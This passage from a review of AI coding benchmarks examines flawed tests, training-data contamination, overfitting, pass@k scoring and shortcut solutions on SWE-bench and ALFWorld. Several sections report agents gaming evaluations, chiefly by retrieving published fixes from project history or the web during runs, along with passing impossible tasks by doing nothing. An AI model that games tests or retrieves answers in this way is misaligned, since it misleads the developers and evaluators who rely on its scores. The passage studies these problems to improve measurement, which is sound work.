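These flaws remained after a screening in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. The audit deliberately chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure should not be applied to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500, and some of the 362 tasks that were not audited may also be flawed.

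In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) examined all 500 tasks. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue text and tests for each task, and asked them to rate on a four-point scale whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict if both models gave it a 3 or 4, which happened for 117 tasks (23%). In one, the task is to stop a date-selection form from crashing when a user submits an enormous year. The test passes only if the form returns exactly the text "0-0-0", which doesn't appear in the issue.

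The method seems fairly accurate. On a separate set of tasks that human reviewers had checked, it flagged 89% of those they identified as too strict and 4% of the sound ones. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

The flagged tasks could simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the excessive requirements and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Counting them as successes would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the top 30 submissions, or about 7 to 12 points. That is probably too generous, because some of the 61% may be wrong patches that benefited from easier tests. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches also passed.

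### Tests that accept wrong solutions

Tests written for one fix can also be too weak. One Django task requires the agent to convert a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test uses only passwords that are already text, so 25 patches passed without doing the conversion. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes this case and a method for generating stronger tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

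An earlier and smaller estimate comes from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), which reports that weak testing inflated success rates by 6.2 points. The size of the error is hard to determine because a patch that behaves differently from the original fix may be equally good. About 30% of the patches that passed behaved differently, but manual inspection found only 28.6% of those to be certainly wrong. New tests that require the original behavior would repeat the mistake in pylint-4551. Such tests could account for part of the larger drop in *SWE-ABS*.

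Looser tests raised the scores of top submissions to SWE-bench Verified by up to 12 points, while stronger tests lowered the leader's score by almost 17 points. The two corrections can't simply be added, because they come from different procedures, each with its own errors, and it isn't clear whether the published scores are too high or too low overall.

An audit's findings also depend on which runs it examines. The February audit started from tasks that a model often failed, which helps find tests that are too strict but is a poor way to find weak ones. *TestJack* (2026) instead audits only passing runs, including 805 on SWE-bench Verified and 751 on SWE-bench Pro. A project's maintainers might still reject a patch that passes stronger tests.

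### How did models pass broken tasks?

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the code and tests of each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both counts may be too low.

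The auditors found four main flaws: tests that were too strict, prompts that left out requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that covered too little of the requested feature. Most of these should make a task harder to pass. Yet the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is above the 66% to 73% that would be the maximum if no broken task could be passed.

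| | Agent pipeline | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Highest score without passing any broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% (587 tasks), at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with tests that cover too little, about | 30 | 69 |
| Passes left to explain, at least | 26 | 36 |

The minimums assume the best model solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of them, it must have passed about 109 broken tasks if 200 are broken, or about 153 if 249 are.

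Weak tests explain part of this, because an incomplete fix can pass them. They were the main flaw in 4.1% of all tasks according to the pipeline and 9.4% according to the human reviewers. Even if the model passed every task with this flaw, it would still have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that were broken in other ways.

The most likely explanation for many of the rest is that a broken task can be unfair but still solvable. A strict test accepts only one of several reasonable solutions, and an agent may happen to choose that one. Aggarwal and Hu rated 258 SWE-bench Pro tasks (35%) as too strict, but they gave more than half of these only the milder rating, for tests that require a detail such as an exact message or order. An agent that follows the project's conventions will sometimes get such details right. Agents also receive a list of requirements and interfaces with each task, which can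 reveal some of the names that the tests require.

Lucky choices and weak tests could explain the 80.3% score if the model also solved about 95% of the sound tasks. This estimate assumes that it passed all the tasks with weak tests and 31% of the other broken ones, the rate at which the top submissions passed flagged tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Solving 95% of the sound tasks is plausible for the strongest model, but it leaves little room for ordinary failures. The 31% is an average over 30 submissions on a different benchmark, and a better model may guess the expected details more often.

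Some agents probably pass by recalling or looking up the original fix instead of working it out. A model may remember the fix from its training data. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning included information from the project's release notes. An agent can also look up the fix during the run if it has access to the project's history or the network. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tries to prevent this by hiding the history and restricting network access.

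The audits may also have labeled some passable tasks as broken. The engineers' judgments matched the agent pipeline's categories in 74% of cases, and stricter standards of evidence give a lower count of broken tasks. For example, *One to More, More to One* (2026), which describes a training method for coding agents, removes a task from SWE-bench Pro only if published evidence shows a problem with that specific task. This rule excludes 113 tasks, or 15%.

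Subtracting 30 points from a score because 30% of the tasks are broken would be wrong, since an agent can pass a broken task with a correct fix. A pass on a task with a strict test usually means the agent fixed the problem and also matched an unstated detail, while a pass on a task with a weak test may mean the fix is incomplete. The overall score doesn't show how many passes are of each kind.

### Do flawed tests change the ranking?

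A grading flaw that affects all agents about equally changes their scores but not their ranking. Ding found this pattern in an October 2026 audit of the gap between what tasks specify and what their graders check. Removing the affected tests did not change the ranking.

Other audits have found changes in rankings. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites an automated audit that found quality problems in over a quarter of tasks. Filtering out those tasks shifted the rankings and raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. The leading agent also fell four places under the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*.

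These results are compatible because the effect on rankings depends on how close the agents' scores are. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leading entries solve 396 tasks each, and six more are within 14 tasks of them. The correction by Aggarwal and Hu adds 27 more tasks to some submissions than to others, which is enough to reorder such a group. If agents were 10 or 20 points apart, the same correction would usually not change their order. Even a stable ranking is little evidence of whether an agent can do 60% or 80% of the work.

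In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful for interpreting gains, because an agent that improves on the full benchmark but not on the cleaner subset may only have become better at meeting unstated requirements.

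### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so a patch that passes 19 of 20 tests gets the same zero as an empty patch. Other benchmarks divide a task into requirements and record which ones the agent meets. If $r_i$ is 1 when the agent meets requirement $i$ and 0 otherwise, the two ways to score a task with $m$ requirements are

$$S_{\text{partial}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{strict}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

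The strict score is 1 only if the agent meets every requirement. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used both rules to score eight models on 842 professional tasks, with and without access to written skills. The table shows the results for the strongest and weakest models, based on the work the agents delivered.

| Model | Requirements met, without skill | Requirements met, with skill | Tasks fully completed, without skill | Tasks fully completed, with skill |
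|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.8% | 85.7% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3% | 70.0% | 6.8% | 12.6% |

With skills, Opus met 1.2 times as many requirements as Haiku but completed 3.2 times as many tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that strong and weak models differ mainly in their ability to satisfy all requirements at once. However, a modest difference in how often models meet single requirements can produce the same pattern, without any separate weakness in combining them. A sample of 100 tasks had 771 requirements, or about eight per task. An agent that met each requirement independently 85.7% of the time would meet all eight in 29% of tasks, while one that met each 70% of the time would do so in 6%. The real completion rates are higher, probably because an agent's failures cluster in the same tasks and because some tasks have fewer requirements.

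Whether Opus appears to benefit more than Haiku from skills also depends on the scoring rule, and on whether gains are measured in points or proportions. Under partial credit, skills raised the share of requirements met by about the same amount for both models, 5.9 points for Opus and 5.7 for Haiku. Under strict scoring, the gains were 19.2 and 5.8 points, which Li and colleagues interpret as evidence that stronger models make better use of written guidance. But both models completed almost 1.9 times as many tasks with skills as without them, so their proportional gains were similar.

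Strict scoring suits work where a person must find and repair any unmet requirement. Partial credit is more informative when hardly any agent finishes a task, since strict scores would then all be near zero. But partial credit can also reward trivial achievements, and requirements that every agent meets raise all the scores without distinguishing between agents. In a closer comparison of three models, Li and colleagues found that all three produced the required deliverable about equally well and differed mainly on requirements about format, content and procedure.

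FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company behind the Devin agent, combines the two rules. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution gets zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted score over many criteria. This keeps an agent from getting credit for tidy code that doesn't work. The leading score of 45.5%, from Claude Opus 5.5, could come from perfect solutions to a bit under half of the tasks, or from acceptable but mediocre solutions to all of them.

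### Models as judges

Many requirements are too loosely worded for an ordinary test to check, so benchmarks increasingly use another language model to grade them. In SkillForgeBench, for example, an evaluation agent reads the trajectory and final files and decides whether the tested agent met each requirement.

A model can also write tests to fit each solution. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) uses a "validation agent" that follows experts' instructions to write tests for each submission. In a case like pylint-4551, such tests could use the function name in the submission. However, two solutions to the same task may get different tests, and the score then depends partly on the model that writes the tests.

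Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers measure a judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people before relying on it. They also want evidence that an agent can't manipulate the judge. WebArena had no such validation, and its judge accepted empty replies to questions whose correct answer was "N/A".

In Aggarwal and Hu's validation, judges' verdicts varied with the model, the run and the instructions. Given the same instructions and tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18% of sound tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4%. Repeating the procedure on a smaller set of 138 tasks changed six of the joint verdicts. Replacing the detailed instructions with a single paragraph reduced the share of flawed tasks that the judges caught from 81% to 72%. These judges assessed tests rather than agents' work, but the same factors can affect a judge of agents.

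Li and colleagues asked two experts to rate a sample of their tasks and scoring criteria. The average ratings were about 4.5 out of 5, and the experts were within one point of each other 95.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the criteria are sensible, although agreement within one point is easy to reach when most ratings are high. The ratings don't measure how often the judge applied a criterion correctly, which determines $a$ and $b$ in the formula for grading errors.

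### One success or every success

Even perfect verdicts leave open how to treat repeated attempts. Pass@k asks for one success in $k$ attempts, and pass^k for $k$ successes. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and with independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. How fast pass^k falls depends on how the agent's successes are spread over the tasks, which an ordinary success rate doesn't measure.

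Two hypothetical agents both have an average success rate of 80%. The steady agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while the split agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and 60% of the time on the other half.

| Agent | Single attempt | pass@2 | pass@8 | pass^2 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 0.8 on every task | 0.80 | 0.96 | over 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Split: 1.0 on half, 0.6 on half | 0.80 | 0.92 | over 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

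Over eight attempts, the steady agent succeeds every time on $0.8^8$, or 17%, of tasks. The split agent does so on $(1 + 0.6^8)/2$, or 51%, nearly all of them from the half it never fails. A company that wants to hand over some of its work completely would prefer the split agent, if it can tell in advance which tasks are in the reliable half. Pass@8 is close to 100% for both agents, so it barely distinguishes them.

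Evaluators don't know $p$ and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Putting the observed success rate into the formulas gives biased results: on average, it makes pass^k too high and pass@k too low. The standard method for pass@k, which *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* also uses, avoids this by counting groups of recorded runs. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimates are

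$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs on a task. There are 45 possible pairs of runs. In 28 of them both runs succeeded, and in one pair both failed. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 28/45, or 62%, and the estimate of pass@2 is 44/45, or 98%.

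Pass@k is a fair measure when something can easily pick out the successful attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics. It is misleading for an agent that books flights or changes customer records, because each attempt has consequences and the customer sees only one. Pass^k is a more relevant measure for that kind of work.

The two measures also magnify different grading errors. If an agent can't do any of the tasks, but the grader mistakenly passes 5% of its runs, independently of one another, the agent's single-attempt score is 5% but its pass@32 is $1-0.95^{32}$, or 81%. Pass^k magnifies the effect of failing correct work. If the grader did so in 2% of runs, a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 85%.

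## How much of a score comes from having seen the test?

An agent can pass a well-designed test because it or its developers had already seen the answer. The model's training data may have included the tasks and their solutions, which researchers call contamination. The agent may look up a published solution during the run. Developers may also try many versions of an agent on the same test set and keep the one that scores best, which fits the agent to those tasks even if the model never sees a solution.

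Contamination and lookup inflate a score by

$$I = e\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

where $e$ is the share of tasks whose answers the agent has seen, $p_1$ is its success rate on those tasks, and $p_0$ is the rate it would have had on the same tasks without seeing the answers. If an agent has seen 65% of the answers but they raise its success rate by only 5 points, the inflation is about 3 points. Most detection methods estimate $e$. Nobody can observe $p_0$, so researchers often use the agent's results on other tasks instead, and any difference in difficulty between the two groups then looks like an effect of exposure.

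### Questioning models about the test

In early 2026, OpenAI looked for signs of contamination in three models: Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and its own GPT-5.2-Chat. It had GPT-5 question each model about every SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each answer contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

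All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for validating usernames and the line numbers of the change. OpenAI published examples like this one but not the share of tasks affected.

Some of the examples are weaker evidence than they look. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from an Astropy task, almost all word for word. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they are in the codebase every agent receives. Quoting them is good evidence that the model trained on Astropy's code, but much weaker evidence that it trained on the fix. The probes can also miss memorized material that none of the questions triggered, and they don't show whether a model uses what it memorized when it works on a task.

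In one case, GPT-5.2 used knowledge of a later version of Django. The hidden tests for the task django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, which Django's release notes also mention. Without the name, even a sensible solution would probably have failed. A programmer who knows recent versions of Django might remember the parameter too, so this is partly ordinary expertise. Such knowledge would not help with a private codebase, because the model can't have read about its later versions.

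OpenAI found much rarer and milder contamination in SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models each issue a little at a time, and human experts judged when a model gave correct details that the prompt had not yet mentioned. Every model did this on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes tasks where a model only named an affected file or function, which it could sometimes have guessed.

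### How much can a model guess?

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, without any code, and asked which file needed editing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched a file that the gold patch changes. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On tasks from popular projects outside the benchmark, no model got more than 53% right according to the paper's text, or 56% according to its chart.

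A correct answer can also come from clues in the issue. One scikit-learn issue, for example, includes sample code that imports `linear_model` and then calls `linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV`, which makes the file's location fairly easy to guess. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without issues that contain file paths or import statements. Their charts give these results for o3:

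| Python tasks | All issues | Issues without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues, mostly from after SWE-bench was built, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember particular tasks and are also biased toward the benchmark's 12 projects. The o3 results support the first claim better than the second. o3 did only slightly better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other projects, so most of its advantage is specific to the older issues. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would newer issues being harder to locate. Reviewers selected the Verified tasks partly for clear descriptions, which may be why o3 did better on them than on the rest of SWE-bench.

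The researchers also ran a test that is harder to pass by guessing. They deleted the functions that a fix changes, asked models to rewrite them, and measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer matched the real code (a token is a word or part of one). For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. A good programmer who had never seen the code would have little reason to choose the same wording, although some code is more predictable. The model may have learned the wording from later versions of the project rather than from the benchmark.

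### Removing tasks the model has probably seen

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated the effect on scores by removing tasks whose fixes were probably in a model's training data. Their method starts by testing whether the model trained on a project at all. It finds pieces of code that recur in the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to predict from the preceding text. The model gets the text before the word, and a hit means that the word appears in one of its many attempts to continue. If a model that had never seen the project would score a hit with probability $P_0$, then the probability of at least $k$ hits in $n$ independent trials is

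$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

For example, if $P_0 = 0.1$, the probability of at least 20 hits in 100 trials is about 0.2%, so that many hits would be strong evidence that the model trained on the project. The full method also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

The next stage, which does not involve the model, searches for the fix in the project's last public version before the model's training cutoff. If every line of the fix has a close match there, the method treats the fix as already seen by the model. In unclear cases, it checks whether the matching code passes the task's tests.

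Wu and colleagues validated the method on three open models whose training data is known. For one of them, StarCoder2, it flagged about 98% of the contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 9% of the clean ones. They then applied it to the ten leading submissions on two public leaderboards. Removing the flagged tasks lowered scores by up to 11.8% in relative terms on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in several programming languages.

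Memory may not explain all of this drop. The first stage flagged every project for every closed model, so for those models the selection depended entirely on what later happened to each fix, and the remaining tasks are mostly those whose fixes developers had since rewritten or removed. Long patches are also less likely to have a match for every line, and they tend to be harder to write. For most of the leading submissions, 174 tasks remain, of which 25 (14%) would take a person one to four hours, compared with 42 of 500 (8%) in the full benchmark.

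The table shows reweighted results for the submissions with the smallest and largest drops. The weights give the remaining tasks the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark.

| Submission | Full benchmark | Remaining tasks | Remaining tasks, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

Reweighting shrinks the drop from 4.1 points to 1.2 for TRAE and from 8.3 to 5.3 for OpenHands. The difficulty categories are broad, so harder tasks may explain some of the remaining drop. But any contaminated tasks that the method missed would hide part of a real memory effect.

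Reweighting does not shrink the 55.9% drop, but the drop depends on very few tasks. An agent using Llama 4 solved 20 of the 128 tasks in the full set (15.6%) and 4 of the 58 remaining tasks (6.9%). If it had solved three more of those 58, the drop would have been about 23%.

Wu and colleagues also found that the relative drop on SWE-bench Verified was 42.5% for GPT-4 but 5% to 15% for models released in 2025. They interpret the smaller drops as better generalization. Difficulty could also explain the difference, since harder tasks usually reduce a weak model's score by a larger proportion.

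Having seen a fix doesn't guarantee success either. The ten leading submissions all failed on 30 tasks whose fixes the method flagged as seen, and on 16 of those tasks the main problem was finding the right place in the code.

### Disguising the codebase

Chen and colleagues made the code in existing tasks look unfamiliar without changing the tests or the required behavior. They renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions, rewrote code near the bug and rephrased the issue. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores for four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. The 14.4-point drop was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which the researchers tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination.

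This avoids comparing different tasks, but the disguise might itself make the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise, although the disguise had lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified by 11.2 points. This supports the idea that familiarity raises scores, but the check is not very sensitive, because a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks. The disguise also stops the model from using knowledge that any experienced Django developer would have, not only any memory of the benchmark.

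### Looking up answers during the run

An agent that can find a fix during the run doesn't need to remember it from training. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark as using code that models had not trained on, and OpenAI found less contamination in it. But the fixes for its public tasks are still on the web, and the project copies given to agents also contained later commits.

A NIST review of models from 2025 found that o3 had used newer code from the web in successful solutions to only 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and that none of the other models had done so.

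A later study from Cursor found a much higher rate. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor, which was not shown which runs had passed, classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Jain then reran the benchmark with the project history hidden and network access limited to installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

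The inflation is much smaller than the 63% suggests. Opus 4.8 originally passed about 637 tasks, about 401 of them by retrieving the fix, and closing access reduced its total passes by only 103. If its other results stayed the same, it still solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had retrieved before. It may have solved some of these from memory, which closing access does not remove.

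In a separate audit, Datacurve, which created the DeepSWE benchmark, found that Opus 4.6 had looked up the answer in over 12% of its reviewed SWE-Bench Pro runs, according to VentureBeat. The same model lost less than a point in Jain's test. The setups differed, but agents often seem to look up answers to problems they could solve anyway.

Restricting the network also blocks documentation, which could lower scores even when a model isn't looking for the answers. The small change for Opus 4.6 suggests that losing documentation matters little, at least for that model. Jain adds that the gap depends on the prompt, because a model told to keep working without stopping made more attempts to find the answer.

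Lookup has a large effect on comparisons between models. Jain also tested SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Model and effort setting | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

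Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with open access and 6.0 points higher with restricted access, about 40% of the open-access gain. Composer 2.5 tied with GPT-5.4 with open access but scored 3.6 points lower with restricted access.

During training, developers can mistake a gain from having seen the answers for progress. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes a sudden jump in scores on SWE-Bench Pro that did not appear on other benchmarks. Poolside traced the jump to answers in the project history. After fixing that, it found other kinds of cheating, some of which it could not prevent by changing the benchmark alone.

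Evaluators restrict agents' access to the network and project history to different degrees. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes runs without network access or project history from after the issue. For SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS hides the history and blocks GitHub, but warns that this may not be enough. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) allows a connection only to the model. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites reports of the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Two scores on a benchmark are therefore comparable only if the agents had the same access.

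Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* allows agents internet access on FrontierCode but scores a run zero if the agent looked up the original solution. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule to Terminal-Bench, where agents aren't penalized for reading documentation, or for searching without success and then working independently. It dropped its subset of SWE-Bench Pro from the index in June 2026, and its methodology gives neither a lookup rate nor a corrected score for that subset.

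Scoring lookups as zero can give a very different result from preventing them. If Jain had scored them as zero, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-bench Pro instead of 73%. A zero is a reasonable penalty for breaking the rules, but it underestimates what the agent can do without the answer.

### Repeated tuning on one test set

Developers can overfit to a benchmark without any leak. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 50%, on 500 tasks. If their results are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 4 points above its true rate on average, by luck. Real versions of the same agent tend to solve the same tasks, which makes this effect smaller.

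Evidence from image recognition suggests that repeated tuning on a test set often inflates scores only to a limited extent. For years, researchers tuned their models on the same public test sets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures. As Bertran, Roth and Wu recount in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over, so repeated tuning was probably not the main cause of the drop. A 2019 study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions also found little evidence of substantial overfitting to public leaderboards.

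Bertran and colleagues argue that gains survive because successful strategies are simple. A researcher may check hundreds of scores, but the final strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. Such a list can't hold much information about individual test examples. Suppose that there are $M$ possible descriptions, fixed before anyone uses the test data, and that the chosen description and the training data fully determine the model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured error rate on $n$ test examples then differs from the true one by at most

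$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 5,000 examples, 1,000 possible descriptions and 95% confidence, the limit is 3.3 points. A million descriptions would raise it only to 4.2 points, because it depends on the logarithm of $M$, the number of possible descriptions.

Researchers tested the idea using research agents built on Claude Opus, on eight machine-learning tasks including income prediction, image recognition and language modeling. An "explorer" agent trained a model, checked its score on a validation set and tried to improve it, for up to several hundred rounds. Another agent condensed the resulting strategy into at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then received only this summary and the training data. It matched or beat the explorer, within a 5% tolerance, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new best score. With an empty summary, it only matched the explorer's first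 attempt.

In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model beat the previous best. On data withheld from the agents, its models did at least as well on all eight tasks as models from explorers that saw exact scores.

The researchers also deliberately caused overfitting by giving explorers the validation examples themselves and telling them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so a failure to reproduce is a useful warning sign but not proof of overfitting.

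These results may not carry over to benchmarks like SWE-bench, partly because those are much smaller. Most of the validation sets in the study had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. With 500 tasks and 1,000 possible descriptions, the theoretical limit on overfitting rises from 3.3 to 10.3 points, which is more than the gap between many leading agents. Actual overfitting could be much smaller.

Some changes to agents are hard to summarize. A better general instruction fits easily into 32 tokens, but a long prompt with advice about particular projects does not. Reinforcement fine-tuning on the test tasks could store details of every task in the model's weights.

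The argument also assumes that the test data affect the result only through the summary or the limited feedback. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have memorized test data before the experiment starts. An agent that can look up answers has another source of information. A strategy can also be short without being good, such as "find the published fix", which takes only a few tokens and works on new tasks from the same source.

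### Testing on newer tasks

A date-split evaluation compares a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training data ends. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live provide tasks for this by continually collecting new issues from GitHub. Their newest tasks can't have been in the training data of models trained earlier, but each task stays new only until developers train the next generation of models.

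Agents can score much lower on new tasks than on older ones. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 newer tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench. The margin of error on the lower score is about 7 points, far too small to explain a difference of almost 30.

Differences in difficulty could explain much of the gap between the model's scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench. Human reviewers screened SWE-bench Verified for clear descriptions and fair tests, while SWE-rebench collects its tasks automatically and from a wider range of projects. Disguising the code lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 11.2 points. Even if lost familiarity caused that entire drop, about 18 points of the gap would remain. Some of those points may come from what the model still remembers despite the disguise, such as the general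 idea of a fix, and the rest would come from differences between the tasks.

Comparing two models can help show how much of a drop in score comes from having seen the old tasks and how much from the new tasks being harder. Suppose model A's training data ends after the old tasks appeared but before the new ones, while model B's ends before both. If A scores 60% on the old tasks and 40% on the new ones, and B scores 45% and 35%, B's 10-point drop can't come from contamination, so it is an estimate of how much harder the new tasks are. The other 10 points of A's drop may come from memory. This assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is less plausible when their abilities differ widely.

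New tasks also make it harder to track progress, because a change in score from one edition to the next may come from the tasks instead of the agents. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing all agents on the same edition. They still have to restrict what the agents can access during the run, because the fix for a task built from a merged pull request is already public when the benchmark adds the task.

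## Can an agent pass without the skill being tested?

An agent that has never seen a benchmark's solutions may still pass by using a shortcut, a way to score without the skill the benchmark is meant to test. The agent that passed impossible tau-bench tasks by doing nothing used a crude shortcut. There is a less obvious one in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Researchers often treat success on ALFWorld as evidence that an agent looks around, notices what it finds and keeps track of what its actions have done. Chen and Chen tested that assumption, first with a simple script and then by altering what trained agents could see.

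### A script that solves every unseen game

The script is called Patrol and contains no language model. It works in three stages:

1. It ranks the kinds of furniture and containers by how often the target object was in each of them in the training games.
2. It visits the ones in the room in that order, opens any that are closed, and checks one fact at each stop: whether the target is there.
3. When it finds the target, it runs a fixed template for the type of task. For a cleaning task, it takes the object, cleans it and puts it in its destination.

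For example, if the task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol might check cabinets 6 and 5, find a bowl in cabinet 4 and finish after ten steps.

Patrol solved all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average. The rule-based expert that comes with ALFWorld solved only 90.3%, although it has access to the game's internal state. Patrol also solved 138 of the 140 seen games, while the expert solved 83.6%. Patrol ran out of steps in both games it failed. In one, the ladle it needed was on a dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in its ranking.

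When Shridhar and colleagues created ALFWorld, they tested an agent that received no feedback. It scored zero, and they concluded that memorizing action sequences was not a feasible strategy. Patrol's success doesn't contradict that result, because Patrol does get feedback, though only one fact per stop. It never has to revise a plan or notice that an action failed. Objects in the unseen rooms tend to be in the same kinds of places as in the training rooms, so a fixed search order works well.

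### The action list as a side channel

Patrol doesn't need to read the room description. The trained agents get a list of permitted commands at every step, in addition to the description. This list is a side channel, a second route for the same information.

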